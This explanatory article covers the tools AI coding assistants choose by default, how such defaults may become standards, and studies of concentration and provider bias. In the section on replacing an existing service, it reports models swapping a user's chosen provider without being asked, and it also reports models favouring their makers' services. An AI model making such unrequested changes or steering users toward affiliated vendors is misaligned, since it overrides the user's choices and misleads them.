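# How the default choices of AI coding assistants shape software standards and shared risk

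## What is a default recommendation, and how can one become a standard?

AI coding assistants use large language models to write or edit code in response to requests in ordinary language. The more independent ones, known as coding agents, also install software, run commands and change many files with little supervision. A request usually leaves many choices open, such as which database to use, whose servers to run on and who may read the stored data. A default recommendation is the tool, service or setting that an assistant chooses when the user has not specified one.

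Ong and Vikati (2026) give a typical case in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They ran Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, on four new projects, with prompts that never named a product. One prompt read "i need a database, what should i use". In the sample answer they print, the project is a web application, and the agent recommends PostgreSQL with Drizzle, a library that lets code work with the database. In the same turn it installs Drizzle, defines the database tables and sets up the connection. An agent can then commit the result, saving it to the project's permanent history, even though the user may never have seen a list of alternatives.

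PostgreSQL is a free database program. Drizzle is a JavaScript library (reusable code that a program imports) for reading and writing database tables. Once a program needs Drizzle to run, Drizzle is one of its dependencies. The agent fetches Drizzle from a package registry, a public catalogue of libraries (npm is the main one for JavaScript), and the installer also downloads any libraries Drizzle itself needs. The database can run on a computer the user supplies or on a hosted service, where a company runs the database and the program reaches it over the internet. Supabase is a hosted service that bundles a database with user login and file storage. The company or project behind a library or service is its provider.

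A configuration default is a setting that stays in force unless someone changes it, such as whether the database accepts connections from any address. The assistant's tendency to pick PostgreSQL is therefore one layer of default, and the settings that PostgreSQL or its host comes with are another. The assistant may keep or overwrite those settings.

Older assistants finished the line a programmer was typing, while an agent works in a loop. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in four steps. The software around the model sends it the task, then scans the reply for requests to use a tool, such as running an installer. The software carries out those requests, asking the user for approval first when a tool counts as sensitive. It then adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back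 to the model, repeating the cycle until the model reports that the task is done. Users can permanently approve a tool, which frees them to work on something else. The agent can then choose a database partway through the loop, and the first thing the user sees may be a finished change.

Some of an agent's choices are not defaults in this sense. If the user asks for MongoDB, a rival database, the agent has no choice to make. Developers can also settle the choice in advance with a project instruction file, a text file often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that lists the tools and conventions agents should follow. Robbes and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub in October 2025 and got about 110,000 matches for CLAUDE.md and 37,500 for AGENTS.md, though such a file need not mention databases. Sometimes the agent asks instead of choosing. In 204 of Ong and Vikati's 2,430 test answers,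 it asked a question or requested permission and made no clear pick.

### Why people keep defaults

Most research on defaults concerns pensions, organ donation and shopping. *Partitioning default effects* (2011) lists three explanations for why people stay with the option they get by doing nothing: changing it takes effort, they read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, and they judge other options against it, so giving it up feels like a loss. Earlier experiments had supported the first two explanations, and the paper's own three experiments support the third. Another, simpler explanation is inattention, because some people never notice that there was a choice.

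All four plausibly apply to the database. Replacing PostgreSQL five minutes after the agent installed it takes one more prompt, but replacing it after a year of collecting customer data takes a separate project. The reference point is the working program on the screen, while the alternative does not exist yet. The choice of database may also be one line in a change that touches dozens of files. As for endorsement, in the *Developer Survey 2026* from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 48% of the people who answered the trust question said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. A user can easily verify that a database works, but checking whether another would have suited the project better is much harder, so the user mostly relies on the assistant's judgment there.

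Columbia Business School's Center for Decision Sciences pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. In a choice between two options, people took the preselected one about 27 percent more. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) points out that results in this literature vary enormously, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. Its experiments tie some of the variation to time, because the default had an advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer.

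It isn't clear whether defaults have a stronger or weaker effect with coding agents than on pension forms. A pension form shows the other options next to the ticked box, while an agent's user often sees only the result, which should make the user more likely to keep the default. But developers who notice that they have a choice of database can usually take as long as they like to make it, which could weaken the effect.

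### From repeated choice to de facto standard

One person who keeps PostgreSQL changes nothing for anyone else. Thousands of people who keep it change the choice that the next person faces.

Suppose two databases, A and B, are equally good, but A happens to have more users. Those users write tutorials and answer each other's questions, so A becomes easier to learn. Companies that sell backup or monitoring tools make them compatible with A first, because more of their customers use it. Employers advertise for people who know A, so students learn it. Each extra user makes the product more useful to the next one, which economists call increasing returns to adoption.

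A large enough lead can override a developer's preference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's preference for B over A is worth ten hours of work, and that every 1,000 existing projects using a technology save a newcomer one hour of figuring things out. The developer will still choose A once it leads by more than 10,000 projects. That choice widens the lead, so B has to improve even more to win the next developer. If this continues long enough, A becomes a de facto standard, a technology that most people use and build for even though no standards body chose it.

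The difficulty of switching tools then keeps the standard in place, though this difficulty varies greatly between kinds of tool. In one of Ong and Vikati's sample answers, the agent moves a project to a different package manager (the program that installs libraries) with four commands. Moving to a different database can mean rewriting every query, converting the stored data and retraining the people who maintain it.

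An assistant's default could speed this up, since the same model answers many people at once and installs the software itself. Ong and Vikati describe it as a new distribution channel, in which one model's training data may come to shape market share more than a marketing budget does. They counted picks in four test projects but offer no market data, so their results don't show whether those picks lead to more customers.

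There are also reasons to expect assistants to make standards less entrenched. Tutorials matter less when an agent can work from an obscure database's manual, and switching databases is easier when an agent can rewrite a program's queries. Defaults can also change between model versions. In the JavaScript web application, Prisma, a competitor of Drizzle, received 79% of the relevant picks with one Claude model and none with a later one. Tutorials, compatible tools and hiring habits take time to build up, and such a default may not last long enough to produce them. Earlier defaults, such as the browsers preinstalled on computers, had more time to do so.

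### Concentration, monoculture, lock-in and bias

Four complaints about defaults are easy to confuse. Concentration means a few options account for most choices. Monoculture means many systems rely on the same component or design, so one flaw affects them all at once. Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a provider after building software around it. Bias is a departure from a stated baseline, such as what developers choose unaided or what other companies' models choose. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

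A hundred programs might all exchange data in JSON, a common text format, but each read it with code that a different team wrote. The choice of format is then completely concentrated, but a bug in one team's code doesn't affect the other ninety-nine programs, and a short script can convert the files to another format. If the developers would have picked JSON anyway, the choice is also unbiased relative to that baseline.

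If ten hosting companies each had a tenth of the customers but all rented machines in the same data centre, one power failure would take everybody offline. This would be true even if customers could move freely between the companies and no assistant favoured any of them. A count of the companies would still suggest healthy variety, because variety at one level can hide sameness at the level below. Claude Code's handling of user login in Ong and Vikati's Python project partly fits this pattern. Wherever they could identify a main choice, the agent had written the login code itself instead of adopting a login service, so no service gained a customer. But they describe that code as relying on two particular libraries, passlib and python-jose, and a flaw in either could affect every program that uses it.

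Customers can be locked in to a product even if it isn't popular and shares no parts with other products. If five databases had equal shares of the market, each with its own query language and code, customers of any one would still have trouble switching to another.

Bias can be just as hard to notice. If a model picks a small email provider 10% of the time, and models from unaffiliated companies pick it 2% of the time, that is a fivefold departure from the baseline in a market that nobody dominates. The size of the departure depends on the baseline used. Redux, a long-established library for tracking what a web page is displaying, got none of the 88 identifiable picks in its category in Ong and Vikati's test. That is a large departure from its market position, but it might be a small one, or none at all, from what experienced developers would choose for a new application. The study has no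 such comparison. Ong and Vikati also say that they cannot separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in the training data.

### How many developers use assistants, and how much code do agents write?

The highest figures come from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. About 39% used Claude Code at work, compared with 21% for GitHub Copilot and 16% for OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code was the main AI coding tool for 31% of all developers surveyed, so that one product's defaults reach many developers.

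Surveys from earlier in the year gave lower numbers. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put daily use of agents at work at 37% in April, up from 14% in 2025. SlashData, a research firm, found that 42% of developers used AI tools or agents inside their coding environment in the first quarter. Some of the gap is probably real growth between winter and summer, and some comes from asking different people different questions. In the autumn, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported that, among those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so daily. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents to that annual survey choose to take part, mostly after seeing it on Stack Overflow's own channels, and that the question about AI use changed in 2026.

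The best survey evidence on how much code agents write is JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same summer survey. On average, developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's work code in full, that 38% was written with some AI help, and that 27% was written by hand. These shares add up to 112% because respondents picked a range for each and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, so the 47% is rough. About 22% of developers said agents wrote more than 80% of their code.

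GitHub activity provides a check that does not depend on memory. Developers there usually submit work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before accepting. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which reports on GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, or about 110 million, up from 17% in March.

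Outside researchers find less agent activity than GitHub reports. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents to some extent by February 2026. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that the share of commits attributed to AI, excluding routine bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026 in the open-source projects it tracked. Claude Code accounted for half of those commits. AI World (2026) counted agents as co-authors on 10% of pull requests to a million critical open-source repositories in May, up from 2% the previous October. These studies miss agents that leave no visible trace, such as a co-author line, so their counts are best read as lower bounds for the projects they cover. They also cover public code, while GitHub's totals generally include private projects.

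Even a perfect count of agent-written code would be too broad a measure of default recommendations, because it would include work where the tools were already chosen. An agent that adds a button to a five-year-old program, for example, uses the database the program already has. Stack Overflow's respondents mainly used AI to write code in areas they already knew (67%) and to debug (61%); only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The share of agents' work in which a choice of tool is still open is probably well below 47%, but none of these surveys measured it.

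## What do assistants choose when the user names no tool?

Researchers test default recommendations by describing a task without naming any tool and recording what the assistant uses. They repeat each request several times because a language model can answer it differently each time.

### Libraries and programming languages

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put such questions to eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-LLM. The models wrote code in a single reply and did not install or run anything. All eight were several generations old when the study appeared in July 2026, so its figures describe an earlier kind of assistant than today's agents.

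To study library choices, the researchers used 525 Python exercises from BigCodeBench, a public collection with a reference solution for each exercise. They excluded any exercise whose description named a library used in its solution. All eight models relied most on the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. No model used more than 39 libraries across the whole set, which Twist and colleagues read as a lack of diversity. But the reference solutions use only 34, so the narrow range may come mostly from the exercises.

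The result for NumPy is better evidence of a habit. In up to 45% of the exercises where a model imported NumPy, the reference solution did not use it, so the import was unnecessary, though not necessarily harmful. The researchers had told the models to use an external library, which could encourage needless imports, but the models' preferences changed little when the researchers varied how strict that instruction was.

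The researchers also asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five new Python projects. For the database project, all eight models used SQLAlchemy, a database library, in at least 99% of their answers. For the web server, 88% of answers used Flask, from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, from 2018. FastAPI was by then gaining stars on GitHub (bookmarks users give projects they like) much faster than Flask. Pandas appeared in 58% of the exercises, while Polars, a newer library that does similar work, never appeared. Stars measure interest more than use or quality, so the newer library was not necessarily better in either case.

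When the researchers left the programming language open too, the models wrote Python for 90% to 97% of general exercises. Python is easy to write but slow to run, so the researchers also described five projects where other languages usually do better, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 pairings of eight models with five projects (58%). For the trading platform, seven of the eight models chose Python more often than any other language. No model used Rust, a fast language that prevents many memory errors, for any of these projects.

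The models usually did not code in the language they recommended. Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages for the same five projects, and its first choice matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 pairings of model and project. The models rarely ranked Python highly and sometimes left it out, yet they mostly wrote in it. A chatbot may therefore recommend one language for a trading platform and use another when asked to build it.

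### What Claude Code installs

Coding agents have more information than these models had because they can read the existing project before they answer. Ong and Vikati's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the source of the database example above, used four new projects: a web application on the Next.js framework, a data-processing service in Python, an invoicing application that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool.

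Ong and Vikati wrote 100 questions, with five phrasings for each of 20 categories of tool, and asked each one in the projects it suited. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered each question three times per project, giving 2,430 answers, of which 2,073 had an identifiable main tool. The researchers restored the project to its original state between questions so that one answer could not influence the next.

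Claude Code's picks clustered heavily in some categories and scattered in others:

| Job | Most frequent pick | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and releasing code automatically | GitHub Actions | 152 of 162 |
| Taking payments | Stripe | 64 of 70 |
| Ready-made parts for web pages | shadcn/ui | 64 of 71 |
| Storing data | PostgreSQL | 73 of 125 |
| Sending email | Resend | 64 of 102 |
| Storing files | Amazon S3 | 38 of 117 |
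| Sending live updates to users | Custom code | 15 of 72 |

The choice of host depended on the project. The hosting company Vercel was the pick in every identifiable answer about deploying the two JavaScript web applications, while a competitor, Railway, was the pick in 82% of those for the Python project. Across all three projects, Vercel appeared in 86 of 112 answers. Traditional cloud providers, such as Amazon, were never the main pick for deployment.

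Claude Code mentions some tools often but never picks them first, so users who accept its first choice don't end up with them. It offered Netlify, a rival of Vercel, as a second choice in 67 answers. It mentioned Redux, which it never picked first, in 23 answers and recommended it as an alternative in two.

The Redux results also complicate Twist and colleagues' finding that models favoured older libraries. In Ong and Vikati's tests, the newer Claude models often chose newer tools. For running background jobs in the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 always picked Celery, which dates from 2009, while Opus 4.6 never did and most often used a feature built into the project's framework. The counts are small, but they suggest that assistants don't simply pick whatever has been popular longest.

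### How solid are the counts?

Ong and Vikati asked few distinct questions in the February study. The 70 payment picks come from five phrasings in two projects, which they repeated nine times each. They calculated their confidence intervals as if every answer were an independent observation, so the intervals are too narrow.

The wording of a question affects the choice in some categories. On average, 76% of a category's phrasings led to the same top tool. All five did for payments, databases and deployment, but no more than two did for caching or file storage. Repeating a question word for word gave the same pick in all three runs 73% of the time. For package managers that figure was 93%, but only three of the five phrasings led to the same top tool. Testing only one phrasing would have made the choice of package manager seem almost fixed.

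The starting project also limits which tools the assistant picks. When Ong and Vikati asked how to build an API in a project that already used FastAPI, Claude Code picked FastAPI every time, which is weak evidence of its preferences. The starting project also partly explains Vercel's success, because Vercel makes Next.js. But Claude Code also picked Vercel every time for the browser application, which does not use Next.js.

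Claude Code also did the counting. Separate copies of the agent read each answer and recorded its main tool, so any quirk in how the model reads could affect the totals. Identifying the main tool takes judgement. For example, the copy that read the sample database answer described earlier recorded Drizzle rather than PostgreSQL.

Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, first extracted picks by pattern matching, then manually reviewed all 1,470 answers and corrected 224 of them, about 15%. Language models may make fewer mistakes than pattern matching. Even a 15% error rate would not overturn a result like 152 of 162, but it could change the leader in a close category.

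Assistants may also pick a tool often because it is the best one. GitHub Actions, for example, could be a frequent choice because it suits most new projects. Neither Ong and Vikati nor Twist and colleagues measured how the chosen tools performed in use.

Ong and Vikati publish through Amplifying, a company whose customers make developer tools. In *For developer tool providers*, Amplifying offers to improve how agents find, understand and use a client's product. The company therefore gains if toolmakers believe that agents' choices matter and that toolmakers can change those choices. This is a reason to be cautious about its advice to vendors and, to a lesser extent, about its counts of which tool agents chose most often.

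### Custom code picks

Claude Code wrote the feature itself instead of adopting an existing tool in 252 of the 2,073 usable answers. Ong and Vikati call this the most common pick, though it spans 12 categories while each product competes in only one or two. It was most common for feature flags, switches that let a developer turn a feature on for only some users. Custom code received 55 of the 80 picks in that category, while LaunchDarkly, which sells a service for managing feature flags, received 17. The agent typically wrote a configuration file and the code to read it. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 custom picks by hand, they judged about 80% genuine and found the rest ambiguous, so the true total is probably somewhat below 252.

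Newer Claude models choose custom code more often. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, from July 2026, put the February questions to two later models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and collected 810 answers from each. The table shows custom code as a share of identifiable picks. The fourth column covers caches, which keep copies of recent results so that a program does not have to fetch them again.

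| Model | Newest training data | All categories | Caching | User login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11% | 0% | 52% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% | 50% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% | 42% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% | 50% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% | 64% |

Amplifying attributes the rise to the newer generation of models, because the two models with the same training cutoff were within a point of each other. That is suggestive, but both models come from the same company. Amplifying also collected the older models' answers in February and the newer ones' in June, so updates to the Claude Code program between those months could have contributed to the rise. User login, however, shows no steady increase.

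Some custom code is meant to be temporary. In 53 of its 163 custom builds, Fable named a product that could later replace its code. It named Redis, a widely used caching program, for all 16 of its caches. In one answer, the agent said it wrote the login code itself because Supabase needs an account and keys that only the user can create. Amplifying calls a custom pick "a deferred sale", but that assumes developers later switch to the named product, and Amplifying has no data on whether they do.

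The effect on concentration is hard to judge. When an agent writes its own cache, no caching product gains a user, but many programs could contain very similar caches written by the same model, with no shared name or version number to connect them. Amplifying counted the custom picks but did not measure how similar their code was.

### How long do the picks last?

The rerun with Fable also gives a rough test of whether defaults last. Between February and July, the most frequent pick stayed the same in 13 of the 19 categories that Amplifying compared. GitHub Actions accounted for all 55 identifiable picks in its category, and Stripe accounted for all 21 in its own. Both look more like lasting defaults than the database libraries that changed from one Claude model to the next.

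Some tools remained the most common choice but lost much of their share. Vercel's share of deployment picks fell from 77% to 50%, partly because other hosts now received about half of the picks for the browser application. The share for shadcn/ui fell from 90% to 52%. Fable still chose it every time for the Next.js application but chose a competitor, Mantine, every time for the browser application.

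The list of changed winners also needs careful reading. Amplifying reports that the leading database library went from SQLModel to Drizzle, but SQLModel is a Python library and Drizzle is a TypeScript one, so they aren't alternatives for the same project. The February totals also pool three models, while the July totals come from Fable alone. One model that always picks the same tool can produce more concentrated totals than three models with different favourites.

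### Do different agents choose the same tools?

A developer's choice of agent affects the tools in the finished program only if agents have different defaults. In March 2026, Ong tested whether they do by putting 60 questions in 12 categories to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. Both agents worked in the same five projects and answered every question three times.

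The assistants had the same most frequent answer in seven of the 12 categories. In six of those, the answer was custom code. In the seventh, searching a program's logs, it was Grafana.

Seven out of 12 overstates the agreement. Custom code was the most common answer for managing website content, for example, but it made up only 24% of Codex's answers and 33% of Claude Code's. Even when both agents choose custom code, they don't adopt the same software, because each writes its own content manager.

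When the agents named products, they often chose different ones. For hosting code on servers close to the user, Codex chose Cloudflare Workers in 49% of answers and Claude Code did so in 9%. For text messages and phone notifications, Claude Code chose Twilio in 59% of answers and Codex did so in 25%.

The project sometimes mattered more than the agent. Both agents usually wrote their own code to control what each user is allowed to do, but in the Ruby on Rails project both mostly chose Pundit, an existing library for that job. Ong included two of the 12 categories because OpenAI or Anthropic had bought a company that competes in them, so the overall agreement rate is not based on a random sample of software choices.

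Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes a larger comparison by Armature, which sells marketing services to toolmakers. Armature ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. It wrote 1,163 prompts in the style of four kinds of user, from beginners who describe a symptom to corporate engineers who add compliance rules. One copy of Google's Gemini model played the user during each session, and another checked the sessions and identified the vendor the assistant chose.

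Given the same task, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all chose the same vendor in 42% of cases. For a feature that lets users talk to the program, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked an OpenAI service and Cursor picked Vapi. Claude Code wrote its own code in 19% of the sessions where that was an option, compared with about 10% for the other two.

Some of Armature's results closely match Amplifying's. Assistants chose Stripe for payments nine times in ten and never chose PayPal, though it came up in 139 sessions. The database results are very different. Neon made up 66% of the picks in Armature's results, but Fable never picked it in Amplifying's July test.

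The likely reason is that the two firms counted different things. Amplifying recorded PostgreSQL as the pick and found that 33% of Fable's database answers named Neon, a company that runs PostgreSQL databases for customers, as a possible host. Armature seems to have recorded the host instead. The same tendency can therefore look like a preference for a free program or for one company's service.

Armature's figures deserve less weight than the number of sessions suggests. It published only 5,292 of the sessions, or 31%, and the agreement rate could differ in the rest. Pinggy also gives the number of code projects as 75 in one place and 51 in another. Like Amplifying, Armature has a business interest in the subject, and it describes the research as part of its work on influencing what coding agents choose.

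Even models from the same company sometimes make different choices. On 248 questions that both answered, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made the same decision about whether to write the code or adopt a tool 95% of the time, but chose the same tool only 80% of the time. For feature-flag services, Fable 5 picked PostHog in all nine runs, while Opus 4.8 split its nine picks among PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Statsig.

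### The language of the question

In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested whether defaults change when the same question is asked in another language. They used Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and two models from Beijing companies, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each in its maker's coding agent. In July 2026 the three agents answered 60 questions in English and Chinese, twice each, across five projects. Ong and Vikati chose only categories with a serious Chinese competitor.

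When the question was in English, any two models gave the same top pick on 59% to 63% of questions, and vendors that mainly serve China received less than 2% of each model's picks. When the question was in Chinese, the main picks included at least one such vendor in 24% of Sonnet 5's answers, 33% of Kimi K3's and 49% of GLM-5.2's. The answers in Chinese recommended more tools, often one for users inside China and another for users elsewhere, which gave Chinese vendors more chances to appear. Western tools still received 63% to 76% of the picks in these answers.

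Some changes in the top pick between languages would have happened anyway. GLM-5.2 changed its top pick in 61% of question pairs when the language changed, and about 35% of the time when Ong and Vikati repeated a question unchanged. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 30% and 21%. The language therefore had a clear effect on GLM-5.2 and a smaller one on Sonnet 5.

Many of the changes make practical sense. All the requests came from internet addresses in the United States, so the language was the main clue that the user might be in China. When asked in Chinese how to show shop locations on a map, GLM-5.2 recommended the Chinese service Amap and explained that Google Maps cannot be used directly inside China. The models' picks shifted most towards Chinese vendors for text messages, maps and payments. For payments, though, they mostly added Alipay and WeChat Pay alongside Stripe, which remained the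 top pick in at least 90% of answers. No model picked a domestic Chinese search product in either language.

Differences between the three models are harder to interpret, because each ran in a different agent with its own hidden instructions, and Kimi K3 had no web access. Comparing the two languages within a single agent avoids that problem, although Ong and Vikati did not have native speakers write the Chinese questions. On this evidence, tests in English overstate how similar assistants' defaults are around the world, at least for services such as text messaging and maps, where the usual American options work badly in China.

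## Do assistants favour particular providers, including their own makers?

Provider bias is a preference in generated code for particular companies' services. Researchers have measured it by comparing models' choices with market shares and with the choices of models from unrelated companies. Comparing with market shares shows which providers gain or lose from models' choices, but comparing with unrelated models is a better test of whether a model favours its own maker.

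### Google and Amazon ahead, Microsoft behind

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, ran the first large study of provider bias in generated code. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' makers have since replaced all seven. The 17,014 prompts covered 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, payments and cloud hosting. Some prompts asked for a new program, and the rest supplied code that already used a particular provider.

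For the new programs, the researchers measured how unevenly each model spread its choices with the Gini index. To calculate it, sort the providers from least used to most used. If n is the number of providers and xᵢ is the number of times the model used provider i, then

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ ÷ (n × Σ xᵢ)

Suppose a model answers 100 times, using one provider 80 times and four others 5 times each. The multipliers (2i − n − 1) are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the top of the fraction is −20 − 10 + 0 + 10 + 320 = 300. The bottom is 5 × 100 = 500, so the index is 0.60. If the model had used each provider 20 times, the index would be 0.

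The median score in the study was 0.80. The highest possible score is (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of providers, so how extreme 0.80 is depends on n. With five providers, it means that one was chosen every time. With ten, it could mean that one was chosen 90% of the time and the other nine split the rest equally. For each scenario, the researchers included in n every provider that any model used. A model that divided its answers evenly among four providers would therefore still score 0.50 if other models had used four more.

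Google's services appeared in more than 78% of the speech-recognition programs and almost 90% of the translation programs, while no provider reached 50% for user login or file storage. In the 15 scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all compete, most models preferred Amazon. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google makes, leaned towards Google, but so did Meta's Llama 3.1. Gemini's preference alone is therefore weak evidence that it favours its maker.

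Microsoft did badly with every model. Its Azure service appeared in only 2% of the cloud-hosting code, although a 2024 report from Hava gave it 23% of the cloud market. Amazon's share of the code was just over 30%, close to its 32% share of the market. The test may explain some of Azure's shortfall. The prompts asked for Python, and Zhang and colleagues note that Microsoft's customers may work more in other languages, such as C#. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which is an odd way to request commercial cloud hosting and could have steered models away from some companies.

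### Replacing a service the user had already chosen

The study began when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to find the error in a voice-control program the researcher had written with Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition framework. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which the researchers describe as a paid service. GPT-3.5 fixed the error and kept Dragonfly.

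Zhang and colleagues examined 571,057 answers to requests about existing code. In 11,582 of them, or 2.0%, the model replaced the user's provider without being asked. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacements were most common when the model debugged code or translated it into Java, since both tasks can involve rewriting the whole program. When the user asked only for extra tests or a new feature, the rate was 0.3%.

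Google was the most common replacement, at 14.9% of cases, and models removed Microsoft most often, at 11.5%. Most replacements therefore went to neither Google nor another tech giant, and some went to free Python libraries. In one example, GPT-4o removed a Google service when the user had asked it only to delete useless code. The original program used that service to set an image's quality from its colours, then compressed the image with an ordinary Python library. Removing the Google call was arguably sensible, though it went beyond the request. GPT-4o had written the starting programs for the study, and the researchers did not check that the programs ran, so some replacements may have repaired code that would never have worked.

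The researchers then showed 50 people with research or development experience two replies each, drawn from the replacement cases. Participants rated the reply acceptable in 87% of their votes. The researchers took this as evidence that 87% of participants failed to notice the change, but a participant could have noticed it and not minded. When the researchers pointed out the change in the Dragonfly case, 66% of participants called it unnecessary and 60% said it undermined the user's right to choose. Many had probably missed the earlier replacements, but the study doesn't show how many.

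### Do models favour their own makers?

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark that measures vertical integration bias, a model's extra tendency to pick its own maker's or partner's services. It has 20 scenarios, such as storing files, transcribing speech and calling a hosted AI model. Google, Amazon and Alibaba offer a suitable service in every scenario, as do Microsoft and OpenAI, which the researchers treat as one provider because of their partnership. IBM offers one in most scenarios.

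The researchers tested ten models from companies in that group, two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, and three models with no such affiliation for comparison: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each scenario contained four small programming tasks. The researchers phrased each task as an ordinary request, as code with gaps to fill, and as a request with a list of suitable services. They collected five answers to each version, for a total of 1,200 answers per model. Every prompt required an outside service, so the models could not avoid choosing one by writing all the code themselves.

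A model's bias is the percentage of its answers that use its affiliated provider, minus the average percentage for the three unaffiliated models on the same tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its answers. The unaffiliated models did so in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of theirs, an average of 28.2%, so Gemini's bias is 18.8 percentage points. On average, the unaffiliated models used Google's services more than half as often as Gemini did.

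The table gives the results for single replies and for agents that build a whole project.

| Model | Affiliation | Bias in single replies (points) | Bias as an agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI/Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
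| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI/Microsoft | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |

In single replies, six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias towards their affiliated provider. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had no clear bias, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite had a significant bias against theirs. Nova-2 Lite used Google in 44.7% of its answers and Amazon, its own maker, in 11.8%. The average bias towards the affiliated provider across all ten models was about 3 points, so the single-reply results don't support a general claim that models favour their makers.

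A bias towards a small provider can also look trivial when measured in percentage points. Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's services in 3.2% of its answers, compared with an average of about 0.2% for the unaffiliated models. That is roughly a fifteenfold difference, though IBM would still gain few customers from it.

The three unaffiliated models are a small and varied baseline, so Catal and colleagues recalculated the results with every possible combination of them. All six positive biases stayed positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias ranged from 13.3 to 28.1 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The researchers also found almost no correlation between a model's bias and its Gini index. Grok had the highest index in single replies, yet it has no affiliated provider in the test. A high Gini index, like those Zhang and colleagues found, is therefore not a sign that a model favours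 its maker.

Showing models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce bias. With the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias fell from 30.9 points to slightly below zero, but Nova Pro's rose from 4.9 to 16.8.

### Agents show more bias

Catal and colleagues then tested seven of the affiliated models and the three unaffiliated ones as agents. In each run, the agent built a ten-file project. Four files repeated the tasks from the single-reply test, two held helper code, and four handled later jobs that needed different services.

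On the four repeated tasks, all seven affiliated models favoured their own provider. The largest bias rose from 18.8 to 39.2 points, and the increase was statistically significant for every model except Granite 4.0 H Small. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the agents did not receive the fill-in-the-blank prompts. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase comes from the prompts that listed alternatives; with ordinary requests, its bias rose only from 30.9 to 39.3 points.

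Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned slightly away from Google in single replies but favoured it by 16.3 points when building a project as an agent. The negative result in single replies came mainly from prompts with a list, and the model was close to neutral on the other two kinds. That result also depended on the baseline, since Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google more than Grok did but less than the other two unaffiliated models. Its bias as an agent was positive for both kinds of prompt and every combination of unaffiliated models. A test of single replies alone would have missed this preference.

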